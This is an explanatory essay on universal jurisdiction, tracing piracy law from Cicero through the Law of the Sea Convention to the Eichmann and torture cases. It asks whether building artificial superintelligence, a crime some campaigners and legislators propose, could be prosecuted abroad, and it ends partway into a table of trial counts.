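# Piracy, universal jurisdiction and the criminalisation of superintelligence development

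## What makes an act a crime that a foreign court can try?

Universal jurisdiction is a state's power to try a crime with no link to that state, one committed abroad by and against foreigners, with none of the state's own interests at stake. It began with piracy. Jurists called the pirate *hostis humani generis*, Latin for "enemy of the human race", and any state that caught him could try him. States have since claimed the same power over torture, genocide and a few other crimes. In the mid-2020s, campaigners and some legislators began to argue that building artificial superintelligence should be a crime. Such a crime would raise the old problem of jurisdiction, because developers could work in a country that permits the work, out of reach of the countries that fear its results.

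Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Those who want to ban it mostly fear that nobody could control it. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that engineers grow AI systems out of data instead of writing them line by line, do not understand what goes on inside them, and are not close to a technique for controlling a system vastly more capable than themselves. Even if one scientist found a solution, he adds, a rival company or country could still go ahead without it. He therefore calls for a prohibition that covers everyone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks in its Statement on Superintelligence for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control,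 and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories. By June 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures.

### Making, applying and enforcing law

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for three powers. A parliament makes law for some kind of conduct, a court applies that law to a defendant, and the police enforce it by arresting people or seizing property. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Fourth), an unofficial but influential digest of US foreign relations law, calls these jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, points out that different rules govern each.

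In criminal cases, the power to make law and the power to try nearly always go together. A judge in a contract dispute may well apply foreign law, but courts rarely apply another state's criminal law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007). Police, however, may hold someone for extradition to a country whose law covers the act even if their own country's law does not. A state with a sound statute and a willing court may still have no defendant to try.

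The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* and the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* collided on the high seas. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him for manslaughter. A court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to cite a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

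The court sided with Turkey in 1927. It held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty allows it, but that at home a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its law to things that people did abroad. Turkey had arrested Demons on Turkish soil. The court observed that Turkey would have broken international law if one of its warships had been at the scene that night and had sent an officer aboard the *Lotus*, even just to take evidence.

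The judgment's permissive approach to claims over foreign conduct has held up less well than its ban on police action abroad. Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, finds that states in practice justify such claims by pointing to a recognised ground, much as a Harvard research project proposed in 1935. Oxman leaves the theoretical question open but still thinks a state must show a sufficient link between itself and the case. The ban on police action abroad remains intact as doctrine. It follows from the equality of states, because each government has authority over the use of force on its own territory, and foreign officers who make an arrest there without its consent usurp that authority.

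States sometimes break the rule. Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, and the UN Security Council responded with a resolution that Ryngaert cites as a clear condemnation. The United States had a suspect named Alvarez-Machain abducted from Mexico, and in 1992 its Supreme Court held that he could still be tried. Oxman notes that the highest courts of France and Israel have taken the same view, and critics have attacked all these decisions. An abduction therefore wrongs the state where it takes place, but a court may still try the person abducted.

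### The five grounds of jurisdiction

States rely on five main grounds to apply criminal law: territory, the nationality of the offender, the nationality of the victim, the protection of vital state interests, and universality. Several states can have a good claim to the same case, and no formal ranking of the grounds determines which state goes first.

Territory is the ground that states invoke most. Several states can invoke it for the same crime, because parts of a crime can happen in different countries. If a swindler in one country persuades a resident of another, by post or online, to send money, each country can treat the fraud as having happened on its territory. In the *Lotus* judgment, the court used similar logic when it equated the sunken collier, where the deaths occurred, with Turkish territory.

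It is still disputed how far a state can base jurisdiction on effects alone. Section 409 of the Restatement, as reprinted by the open casebook publisher H2O, recognises a state's power over conduct with "a substantial effect within its territory". Ryngaert would not accept a mere effect without some genuine connection, and also doubts prosecutions that depend on an email having passed through a local server. Campaigners fear that superintelligence would harm every country at once, which would give every country a claim to jurisdiction. But a training run that has not yet hurt anyone has caused no injury or damage abroad, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that danger is itself an effect.

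A state may also punish its own nationals for what they do abroad. The UN Convention against Torture, for example, obliges each member state to establish jurisdiction over its citizens who commit torture in other countries. Many states use this ground only for serious offences, or for acts that are also crimes where they took place, though international law does not seem to require either limit. States differ on which companies count as their nationals. Some go by where a company is incorporated, others by where it has its seat, and for some purposes a state may go by who controls it. The United States has relied on control to apply sanctions rules to foreign subsidiaries of American firms, despite European protests.

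Jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality is more contested. When flight MH17 came down over Ukraine in 2014, 196 Dutch nationals died, and Dutch prosecutors charged those they held responsible. For the passengers who were not Dutch, the Netherlands relied on a separate agreement in which Ukraine transferred jurisdiction. The usual objection to jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality is that nobody can know the criminal law of every country whose citizens travel. States that use it tend to respond by reserving it for grave crimes or by requiring that the act be a crime where it happened.

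Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that attack its vital interests, the standard example being forgery of its currency. The traditional list of such offences is short, but international law sets no clear limit on what a state may call a threat to its security. China's 2020 national security law for Hong Kong applies on its face to non-residents who commit offences against Hong Kong from outside it, and Ryngaert is unsure how far a law that broad violates the rules on jurisdiction. A government that regarded a foreign superintelligence project as a threat to its survival could claim jurisdiction on the same basis, though other governments could refuse to help.

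Universal jurisdiction rests on the gravity of the offence and needs no such link. Under the Dutch International Crimes Act of 2003, for instance, a court in the Netherlands can try a foreigner for war crimes committed against other foreigners abroad, once the suspect is in the Netherlands. Most national codes also require the suspect to be present. Trials remain few and mostly concern low- and mid-level offenders who fled the country where the crime took place and settled elsewhere.

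A state cannot add to the list of universal crimes by itself. Each country writes its own statute, but treaties and general international law determine which offences qualify, as Oxman explains. A parliament that added superintelligence development to its universal jurisdiction act would bind only its own judges. The state could cite the *Lotus* judgment to argue that no rule forbids such a law. That argument is respectable but weak today, because states expect one another to point to an accepted ground for jurisdiction.

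### National crimes, treaty crimes and core international crimes

The grounds of jurisdiction determine which state may try an act. The source of the prohibition is a separate matter that affects how many states will accept a trial.

An ordinary national crime exists because one country's legislature created it, and the same conduct may be legal in another country. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a crime of this kind in the United States, with up to twenty years in prison. Such a law could cover some conduct abroad on territorial, nationality or protective grounds, but it would not make that conduct a crime under any other country's law.

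A treaty crime is an act that states have agreed to punish in their own courts. Aircraft hijacking is one, under a 1970 convention. Each national legislature still has to write the offence into its code, and a national court holds the trial. The treaty usually adds a duty to prosecute or extradite (*aut dedere aut judicare*), under which a member state that finds a suspect on its territory must either try them or hand them over to a state that will. In principle, the treaty applies only among its members, and a state cannot invoke it against nationals of a country that never ratified it. Ryngaert notes that some national statutes ignore this limit.

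The core international crimes are genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. International law itself makes individuals liable for these crimes, so an official who ordered a massacre cannot use a domestic law that permitted it as a defence. An international court can also try them, although the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally needs a link to the territory or nationals of a state that accepts its authority. The categories are not clear-cut, since Ryngaert lists torture beside the core crimes even though the duty to prosecute torturers comes from a treaty, and piracy is older than these categories.

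### "Illicit" development and the missing law

Developing superintelligence is "illicit" only if it breaks a law, and as of December 2026 no international law prohibits it. No treaty bans it, and it is not a core international crime. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in the United States and the United Kingdom, but a bill creates no offence until a legislature passes it.

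Governments have so far signed only political texts. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). November's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) affirms a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe, secure and widely available, so its signatories are far from making that development a crime.

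### An engineer changes planes

A hypothetical case shows how the rules apply together. A company registered in state A trains a superintelligent system in a data centre in state B, which bans such training. The company's chief engineer, who directs the work, is a national of state C. On her way home afterwards, she changes planes in state D, which has made such work a crime and intends its law to cover work done abroad. A and C have not adopted a ban. The bans in B and D are national laws, since no treaty exists.

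| State | Link to the case | Law on such work | Ground for trying the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Registration of the company | No ban | None from the registration alone, which links A to the company |
| B | Site of the training run | Banned | Territory |
| C | Nationality of the engineer | No ban | Nationality of the offender, but no offence to charge |
| D | A stop at the airport | A crime | Doubtful |

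B has the best claim to try the engineer but does not have her in custody. D's police would be acting on their own territory if they detained her, and in that sense the detention would be lawful, as it was when the Turkish police detained Lieutenant Demons. But Turkey also had the loss of a Turkish ship and the deaths of eight citizens to connect it to the case, whereas D's only connection is that she is changing flights there. To try her, D would have to show that the run threatened its vital interests or had effects on its territory, or that international law already lets any state punish the building of superintelligence as a crime. Her brief presence would add little to D's claim. Oxman reports doubt about whether international law allows a state to try someone in transit when physical presence is its only link to the case.

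## Why could any state try a pirate?

If the traveller in state D's custody had been a pirate, D's courts could have tried her even if D had no link to the crime. Nearly all international lawyers accept that rule, and until the twentieth century it covered only piracy, but they disagree about the reason for it. Many judges and scholars have assumed that the rule exists because states found piracy uniquely wicked. Others think it mattered more that pirates worked on the high seas, threatened everyone's trade or had no government to speak up for them. The reason affects which newer crimes piracy can serve as a precedent for. Advocates have since cited it as a precedent for slave trading and torture.

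### From Cicero to Coke

Lawyers usually trace the rule to the Roman statesman Cicero. In *De officiis* (*On Duties*, 44 BC), he asked when a person must keep an oath to an enemy. He held that an oath to a lawful enemy in war was binding, but that a man who promised pirates a ransom for his life and did not pay committed no fraud, even if he had sworn to pay. He wrote that a pirate is the common enemy of all (*communis hostis omnium*) rather than a lawful enemy, and that nobody can share good faith or an oath with him.

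Cicero did not discuss which city's courts could try a pirate. Chadwick (2019), in *Emerging Voices*, identifies Cicero's targets as the seafaring tribes of Cilicia, on the southern coast of modern Turkey. The legal scholar Kontorovich, in *The Piracy Analogy*, adds that *hostis* meant a foe in war, and that the phrase at first described raiders who had some political organisation and actually fought all their neighbours. Later jurists applied it to ordinary robbers.

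In the fourteenth century, the Italian jurist Bartolus turned "enemy of all" into *hostes humani generis*, enemies of the human race. Legal histories often cite him as the link between Roman and modern law. Sicking (2018), in *‘God’s Friend, the Whole World’s Enemy’*, doubts that any such link exists. Lawyers returned to Cicero only when they revived Roman law in the twelfth century, and when Bartolus later drew his distinction, nobody applied it in practice. For most of the Middle Ages, Europeans did not treat robbery at sea as a serious crime. Under a thirteenth-century Catalan code, the skipper and merchants of a trading ship could decide together to attack an enemy vessel and divide the loot. Victims of piracy generally sued for compensation.

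Trading cities such as Hamburg, where executions for piracy are recorded from 1400, seem to have led the change. Even there, the label depended on who was using it. The Victual Brothers had fought at sea for the Duke of Mecklenburg against Queen Margaret of Denmark, but the German trading cities treated them as pirates. When Genoa made peace with its rival Savona in 1397, many captains whom the Genoese had called pirates retroactively became lawful fighters.

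Alberico Gentili, an Italian who taught law at Oxford, connected piracy with the law of nations in the late sixteenth century, and the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius did the same in the early seventeenth. The statement that any pirate "is justiciable by any State anywhere" comes from a British opinion of 1934, *In re Piracy Jure Gentium*, which cited a passage of Grotius in support. *Hostes humani generis* (Alcaide Fernández, 2012) credits the statement to Grotius himself. In the cited passage, Grotius wrote that kings had a right to punish gross violations of the law of nature or of nations, whoever the victims were. His claim covered far more than piracy, and he made it in a chapter on punishment that also dealt with wars to punish wrongdoers.

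The English judge Edward Coke used the phrase *hostis humani generis* ("enemy of mankind") in a discussion of treason in the third part of his *Institutes*, which appeared in 1644. He explained that in the Middle Ages an English subject who robbed another at sea had committed a kind of treason, because he was an enemy of mankind and had also broken his allegiance. A foreigner who did the same was also an enemy of mankind, but he was not a traitor because he owed no allegiance. Coke gave English lawyers the phrase but did not use it to claim power over foreigners.

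### The trials of 1696 and 1820

In 1694 Henry Every led a mutiny on an English ship, the *Charles II*, at the Spanish port of La Coruña. He renamed the ship the *Fancy* and sailed for the Indian Ocean, where in 1695 his crew plundered the *Ganj-i-Sawai*, a treasure ship belonging to the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb. The emperor's officials retaliated against the English East India Company, and the government in London badly wanted convictions. Every escaped, but six of his men stood trial at the Old Bailey in October 1696.

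Sir Charles Hedges, the Admiralty judge, told the grand jury that piracy was "only a sea term for robbery". He claimed that the king, like other rulers, could punish it in the remotest seas, whether the victim was English or foreign, so long as England was at peace with the victim's country. The trial jury acquitted all six men of robbing the emperor's ship. Prosecutors then charged them with stealing the *Charles II*. One man pleaded guilty, and a second jury convicted the other five, who were hanged. Hedges had described something close to universal jurisdiction, but the convictions did not require it, because the defendants were Englishmen who had stolen an English ship.

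*United States v. Smith* (1820) arose from an 1819 statute that prescribed death for piracy "as defined by the law of nations". Thomas Smith had served on the *Creola*, a private warship commissioned by Buenos Aires, which was at war with Spain. In March 1819 he and others mutinied in port at Margarita, an island off Venezuela. They seized another private warship, put to sea without any commission and robbed a Spanish vessel. The US Supreme Court had to decide whether the law of nations defined piracy clearly enough to support a death sentence.

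Justice Joseph Story held that the law of nations defined piracy with reasonable certainty. In a long footnote he collected English and continental authorities who agreed that piracy was robbery at sea, and he observed that nations punished "all persons, whether natives or foreigners" for it. Smith's crime depended on his having no commission. A few weeks earlier, aboard the *Creola*, which had one, he could have taken the same Spanish ship as a lawful prize.

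### The definition in the Law of the Sea Convention

The modern rules are in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Alcaide Fernández traces their wording to a 1932 draft by a Harvard research group. The UN's International Law Commission followed that draft closely, and states adopted the result in a 1958 treaty and later carried it into the 1982 convention. Lawyers widely regard the piracy articles as customary law, which also binds states outside the convention.

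Article 101 defines piracy as an illegal act of violence or detention, or an act of plunder, that the crew or passengers of a private ship commit for private ends, on the high seas, against another ship or the people or property aboard it. The definition also covers private aircraft.

**Violence, detention or plunder** covers more than the robbery in Story's definition. In the 1934 case, armed men in two Chinese junks chased a Chinese cargo junk on the high seas for more than half an hour and fired on it. Passing steamships intervened before the attackers could steal anything, and a British warship took the attackers to Hong Kong for trial. The Privy Council, Britain's court of appeal for its colonies, advised that a failed attempt at robbery was still piracy.

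Piracy must be committed for "private ends", which Shearer (2010), in *Piracy*, takes to mean private gain. On the other main reading, any purpose is private if no state has authorised the act. A US appeals court took that view in 2013, when it ruled against the environmental group Sea Shepherd, whose members had rammed Japanese whaling ships out of conviction. Kontorovich's history supports the court, because greed cannot have been what separated pirates from licensed raiders if both were after money.

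Piracy must be committed from a private ship, so a navy crew commits it only if it has mutinied and taken control of its vessel. The attackers must also come from a different ship than the victims. In 1985, Palestinian gunmen boarded the Italian liner *Achille Lauro* as passengers and then hijacked it, and most lawyers concluded that this was not piracy. States adopted a treaty in 1988 to cover such attacks.

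The piracy rules apply on the seas beyond any country's territorial sea, which extends up to twelve nautical miles from the coast. This includes the wider zone where the coastal state controls fishing and minerals. An attack inside the territorial sea falls under the coastal state's jurisdiction.

Article 101 also covers anyone who knowingly takes part in operating a pirate ship, incites piracy or intentionally facilitates it. Another US appeals court held in 2013 that a ransom negotiator could be guilty of aiding pirates even if he was not on the high seas at the time.

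Article 105 permits every state to seize a pirate ship on the high seas, or in any other place outside all states' jurisdiction, and to arrest the people on board. States may therefore enforce laws against piracy there as well as make them. The enforcement power is exceptional, because normally only the state where a ship is registered may stop it on the high seas. It ends at the edge of another state's territory, where the usual ban on arrests by foreign officers applies.

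The courts of the state "which carried out the seizure" may then decide on penalties. Read strictly, this covers only the seizing state's courts, while the popular version of the rule lets any state try a pirate. *Piracy and Universal Jurisdiction* (Paige, 2013) relies partly on article 105 to argue that piracy is not one of the crimes that every state may try because of their heinousness. The usual reply is that the article permits the seizing state to try pirates but does not forbid other states from doing so under customary law. On either reading, a state may release a captured pirate without prosecuting.

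### The privateer's licence

From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, governments issued licences called letters of marque, which allowed private ships, known as privateers, to rob enemy merchant ships. A captain brought a captured vessel before an Admiralty court, which checked that he had stayed within his licence, then sold the vessel. The government usually took a tenth, and the owners and crew split the rest. During the American Revolution, the Continental Congress issued 1,697 letters of marque and the individual states issued hundreds more. These privateers captured roughly 2,208 British vessels. Officials made few inquiries about applicants. Most European powers gave up privateering in the Paris Declaration of 1856, though the United States did not sign.

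Pirates and privateers attacked merchant ships in the same way. They tried first to frighten the crew into surrender, and opened fire if that failed. Yet other countries treated a captured privateer as a prisoner of war but could hang a pirate. Any explanation of universal jurisdiction over piracy has to account for this difference in treatment.

Kontorovich uses privateering, or sea robbery under a government licence, as evidence against the idea that states singled out piracy for its exceptional wickedness. If sea robbery had appalled people as genocide and torture do now, he argues, a licence from a minor provincial official could not have made it respectable, just as none would excuse genocide today. He also points out that lawyers ranked murder and treason above robbery, and that murder at sea did not become a universal crime. The seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale even called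 murderers *hostes humani generis* (enemies of mankind), without suggesting that any country could try them. Kontorovich thinks the death penalty for piracy is also weak evidence of exceptional wickedness. Societies often punish a crime harshly because they seldom catch offenders, as when horse thieves were hanged in the American West.

Kontorovich accepts that a licence can change the morality of an act. Most people, for example, do not regard soldiers who kill with their government's authority as murderers. But he doubts that this applied to privateers, because people at the time saw so little moral difference between them and pirates. A Virginia court in the 1790s called privateering licensed piracy and asked whether the licence could "consecrate" it.

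Chadwick offers a stronger reply. He agrees that robbery is not comparable to genocide, but finds that early eighteenth-century courts and governments came to see piracy as a grave threat to states and the commerce they depended on. At Captain William Kidd's trial in London in 1701, pirates were called "the enemies to all mankind". In 1705 a Scottish court trying the English captain Thomas Green declared that all mankind had an interest in pursuing pirates wherever they were. On this account, piracy was heinous by the standards of its day, and courts that try torturers now are likewise protecting what people of their own time value most.

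This is good evidence of how judges talked, and it weakens Kontorovich's claim that the gravity of the crime had nothing to do with the rule. But the gravity Chadwick describes lay in the danger to trade and to the authority of states, and he says that piracy and the modern crimes shocked people for fundamentally different reasons. His argument therefore supports the theory that piracy threatened everyone's trade more than it supports the theory that piracy was uniquely evil.

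The theory that any state could try a pirate because piracy harmed every state's trade is still popular. The Jerusalem Center's *Piracy and International Law* notes that one ship may belong to owners in one country, fly the flag of a second, carry cargo for five others and have a crew from still more. Attacks also raise insurance costs for everybody. A privateer was less of a general threat because his licence only let him attack certain countries' ships and usually spared neutrals. But in practice privateers did enormous damage, and many pirates mostly robbed the ships of one or two nations. In *The Ambrose Light* (1885), an American judge doubted that any pirate had ever attacked all ships alike. A state whose trade suffered would also have had its own interest in the case, so it would have had less need of a rule that let states with no such interest try pirates.

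Others argue that because no state rules the high seas, every state may have had to police them. That would explain why robbery on land stayed a local matter, but not why universal jurisdiction left out privateers, who also attacked ships on the high seas. Every merchant ship also had a flag, and the flag state could always punish an attack on it, so the sea was not quite lawless. Kontorovich adds that patrols were scarce because each country hoped another would pay for them. Letting more countries try pirates, when those countries had even less at stake, would not have helped.

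The remaining explanation is that no state took responsibility for a pirate or protected him. A privateer's victims could complain to the government that had licensed him, and that government could be expected to object if a foreign court hanged him. This explanation fits the legal distinction between pirates and privateers almost exactly, and it also explains why courts spent so much effort deciding whether commissions from rebels were valid. In the American Civil War, Union courts convicted Confederate privateers of piracy because they did not recognise the Confederacy. Lincoln made sure that none of them hanged, since the Confederates held Union prisoners and could retaliate. The Confederacy was therefore able to protect its privateers even though the courts treated them as having no state.

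*"Piracy" in the Twentieth Century*, a chapter of Rubin's history of piracy law, further supports this explanation. British officials in the nineteenth century called almost any foreigners "pirates" if they wanted to use force against them, but attempts to extend universal jurisdiction beyond stateless pirates failed. Kontorovich cautions that although pirates may have had no state to protect them, their victims did, and Britain could well have objected if France had tried men who robbed only British ships. Still, of the four explanations, statelessness best accounts for the privateer.

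### How often states used the power

There may have been little reason to settle the question, because states almost never relied on the rule. Rubin's history lists fewer than five cases in three hundred years in which a court tried pirates on universal jurisdiction alone. The true number must be higher, as Kontorovich concedes, since records in remote ports were poor and naval captains sometimes hanged pirates without a trial. Chadwick's two cases do not add to the count, because an English court tried Kidd, a British subject, and the Scots suspected Green of attacking a Scottish ship.

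Kontorovich suggested in *A Positive Theory of Universal Jurisdiction* (2004), and developed the idea in *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* (2019), that letting any state try a pirate mainly spared states from having to prove their own connection to the crime. Pirates carried several flags and forged papers, repainted their ships and threw logbooks away. By the time a navy caught them, the witnesses might be on the other side of the world. A state could be fairly sure that the crew included its nationals or had robbed its ships and still be unable to prove it.

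Kontorovich's best example is *United States v. Holmes*, which the Supreme Court decided in the same year as *Smith*. The captured ship seemed to be Spanish, but no document or witness established that. The attackers had sailed from Buenos Aires with a crew of Frenchmen, Englishmen and Americans and had no papers. One of their captains was American, and one of their ships was built in Baltimore. The court put the burden on the prisoners to prove that their ship belonged to some other nation. This theory also fits privateers, whose commissions showed which state they sailed for. With so few cases, though, Kontorovich calls the historical evidence only suggestive.

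States with no stake in a case were reluctant to try pirates. In the early 1830s a Royal Navy officer, Captain Trotter, captured a crew who had robbed an American brig. Britain sent them to the United States instead of trying them. Story, who presided at the trial in Boston, praised Trotter to the jury and said that he "was under no obligation to trouble himself about pirates".

In *An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy* (2010), Kontorovich and Steven Art compared the number of prosecutions that rested on universal jurisdiction with the number of reported pirate attacks on the high seas, which maritime organisations record fairly well. From 1998 to 2007, fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks led to such a prosecution. The share rose after Somali piracy surged in 2008 but stayed below 4 per cent. These figures do not measure reluctance alone, because many pirates got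 away. But navies also released pirates they had caught, and routinely cited the cost of trials and prison. Kontorovich quotes a 2014 survey of 33 officials involved in anti-piracy work, which found that the first question after almost every attack was still whether anyone was willing to prosecute, and that often no one was.

Trials then became much more common. *Prosecuting Maritime Piracy* (Scharf, Newton and Sterio) reports that 20 countries brought more than 1,000 Somali pirates to justice between 2008 and 2012. Garrod (2019), in *The Emergence of “Universal Jurisdiction” in Response to Somali Piracy*, counted 1,248 suspects tried in 23 states over the ten years from 2006, but denies that these were universal jurisdiction cases in the usual sense. Thirteen states with warships in the area tried 22 per cent of the suspects, in cases where the pirates had harmed those states' ships, nationals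 or companies. Ten states in the region tried the other 78 per cent, and 43 per cent of those regional prosecutions took place in Somalia.

Regional states other than Somalia tried the remaining suspects, about 44 per cent of the total. Garrod finds that these states either had a close link to the attack or acted for the country that had made the capture, under agreements that brought them money and other benefits. In the second case, he treats the capturing country's link as sufficient. Kontorovich calls this arrangement "universality for hire". It is universal jurisdiction on the ordinary definition, because a court that tries Somalis for an attack on a foreign ship has no connection of its own to the crime, whoever pays for the trial.

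## How did universal jurisdiction spread beyond piracy, and how often is it used?

Governments first tried to extend the law of piracy to slave trading, but mostly failed. Universal jurisdiction expanded to genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture only after the Second World War, and courts have used it sparingly since. Langer and Eason (2019), in *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction*, identified 61 defendants tried for those crimes under universal jurisdiction between 1961 and 2017. About twenty times as many Somali piracy suspects stood trial in a single decade, though lawyers dispute how many of the piracy trials relied on universal jurisdiction.

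### Slave traders as pirates

In 1820 the US Congress declared slave trading at sea to be piracy, with death as the penalty, and the British Parliament did the same in 1824. Both legislatures aimed mainly at their own people. The American Act covered US citizens who served on foreign slave ships, but foreigners only if they served on a ship that Americans owned or ran, so the French crew of a French slave ship committed no crime under it.

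An English judge had already explained why Britain could not simply arrest such a crew. In 1816 a British cutter fought and captured the French ship *Le Louis* off West Africa, and a court in Sierra Leone confiscated the ship as a slaver. Sir William Scott of the Admiralty court in London reversed that decision in 1817. He held that no navy could stop and search another country's merchant ships on the high seas in peacetime unless they were pirates. In his view, slave traders were not pirates, because they did not prey on the shipping of all nations and European governments had long permitted their business. Britain therefore could not enforce its own ban on the slave trade against the French.

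*The Antelope* reached the US Supreme Court after Congress had passed its statute. An American revenue cutter had seized the ship off Florida in 1820 with about 280 captive Africans aboard, and Spanish and Portuguese claimants demanded them as property. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature but not to the law of nations, because so many nations had practised it. He held that only a statute could make it piracy, and that a statute's force "cannot transcend the legislative power of the state which may enact it". The court awarded some of the Africans to the Spanish claimants.

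A legislature can therefore define any act by its own people as piracy and punish it as such, but it cannot board foreign ships or try foreign crews by right unless other states accept a rule allowing it. Federal authorities in New York hanged Nathaniel Gordon under the 1820 Act in 1862, but the United States did not need universal jurisdiction to try him because he was an American captain.

Moral condemnation was not enough to establish universal jurisdiction either. In 1815 eight European powers declared the slave trade "repugnant to the principles of humanity and universal morality", but according to *Hostes humani generis* the declaration did not oblige them to prohibit it. Britain spent more than a century asking other governments for a rule like the one on piracy. It failed at the Congress of Verona in 1822. In 1841 five powers signed a treaty in London that deemed the trade piracy,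 but France never ratified it, and it left captured crews to the courts of their own countries. Bilateral agreements worked better, and by 1882 more than fifty of them allowed navies to search suspected slavers under foreign flags. Britain sought a general rule again while the slavery conventions of 1926 and 1956 were being negotiated, but other delegations refused. The Law of the Sea Convention still gives states no universal jurisdiction over slave traders.

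In 1922, naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that would have extended universal jurisdiction to submarine warfare. Anyone who broke its rules on attacking merchant ships could be tried "as if for an act of piracy" in any country where they were found. The treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it.

### Nuremberg and Eichmann

The victors of the Second World War made individuals answer for crimes under international law, which these treaties had failed to do. At Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946, an international tribunal tried leading Nazis for crimes against peace, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The defence argued that international law bound states and not individuals. The judges replied that men commit such crimes, not "abstract entities", and that courts could enforce international law only by punishing those men.

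At Nuremberg, the American prosecutor Robert Jackson mentioned piracy in his opening speech as evidence that international law had long held individuals responsible. But the judges based their authority on the Allies' power to make law for Germany after its surrender. They added that the four governments had done together what any one of them could have done alone. That remark is compatible with both universal jurisdiction and the ordinary rights of an occupying power. Nuremberg's lasting contribution was a set of crimes that later courts could treat as the concern of every state.

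Israel brought the first well-known case of that kind against Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Israeli agents had abducted him from Argentina, and the UN Security Council asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation" to Argentina. In August 1960 the two governments declared the incident closed. The Jerusalem District Court rejected Eichmann's argument that it could not try a kidnapped man, partly because Argentina had settled its complaint.

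Eichmann had a better argument about jurisdiction. He had acted in Europe, against people who were not Israelis, before Israel existed, and he was charged under an Israeli statute of 1950. In December 1961 the trial court held that his crimes had struck at all of humanity, so any state could punish them as it could punish piracy. It also held that Israel had a particular connection to crimes intended to destroy the Jewish people. When Israel's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1962, it reasoned that universal jurisdiction protects the vital interests and moral values of the international community. It preferred this explanation to the view that piracy was a special case because it happened on the high seas.

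The judges relied on piracy because they needed an example of one state punishing on behalf of all, and no other crime had so settled a rule. They took from it the principle that a crime's gravity can justify universal jurisdiction, but of the principles they could have drawn from piracy, this is the one that the history of privateering supports least. The conviction did not depend on piracy alone, since the court could also rely on Israel's link with the victims.

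The comparison counted for more in the case of John Demjanjuk, whom Israel accused of murdering Jews as a guard at the Treblinka death camp. Israel asked the United States to extradite him, and in 1985 a US appeals court had to decide whether Israel had jurisdiction over crimes in occupied Poland. It held that any nation could try such offenders because they were common enemies of mankind, and it allowed the extradition. (Israel's Supreme Court acquitted him in 1993, because of doubt that he was the guard in question.)

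### The torturer as an enemy of mankind

The best-known sentence about pirates in modern human rights law comes from a US civil case, *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980). Judge Irving Kaufman wrote that for purposes of civil liability the torturer had become, "like the pirate and slave trader before him", an enemy of all mankind. In 1976 Américo Peña-Irala, a police inspector in Paraguay, had tortured to death Joelito Filártiga, the seventeen-year-old son of a government opponent. The victim's sister later found Peña-Irala living in Brooklyn, and the family sued him for damages under a 1789 US statute that lets foreigners sue over violations of the law of nations. The appeals court allowed the suit to go ahead because it held that torture by an official was such a violation.

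The decision did not depend on the phrase. Kaufman had already shown from treaties, UN declarations and national constitutions that states condemned torture, and the 1789 statute gave the court jurisdiction. It was a civil case, with no prosecutor and no prison sentence. Peña-Irala had already left the country when the court ruled, and the family later won a judgment of about $10 million that it could not collect. Kaufman's comparison with the slave trader was also historically shaky, since Scott and Marshall had both refused to treat the slave trader as a pirate under the law of nations.

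The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia quoted the phrase from *Filártiga* in *Prosecutor v. Furundžija* (1998). Anto Furundžija, the commander of a Bosnian Croat military police unit, interrogated a Muslim woman while another soldier beat and raped her. The tribunal convicted him of war crimes, including torture, and sentenced him to ten years. In discussing the ban on torture, the judges also wrote that every state may investigate, prosecute and punish, or extradite, torturers present on its territory.

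The judges did not need to decide that point. The UN Security Council had created the tribunal and given it power to try war crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia, so its authority over Furundžija did not depend on whether a country unconnected to the crime could try him. Later courts have nevertheless cited the passage as evidence of customary law, and this repetition has given the pirate comparison some influence.

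States that claim universal jurisdiction today rarely need it. Langer (2011), in *The Diplomacy of Universal Jurisdiction*, writes that they base their claims on customary law and on a group of treaties that includes the Geneva Conventions and the Torture Convention. He writes that none of these treaties expressly mentions universal jurisdiction, but various states have read them as permitting or even requiring it. The extension to torture and war crimes thus rests on agreement among states, which Britain could not get for the slave trade.

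### Complaints and trials since 1961

Langer's 2011 survey covered genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture, but not piracy. He found 1,051 criminal complaints and 32 completed trials between the Eichmann case and June 2010. He and Eason then extended the search to the end of 2017 and found 29 more trials. They also added 911 complaints, including some older ones he had missed. They counted each defendant separately, so a joint trial of four people counts as four trials.

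| Period | Complaints and official inquiries | Completed trials |
|---|---|---|
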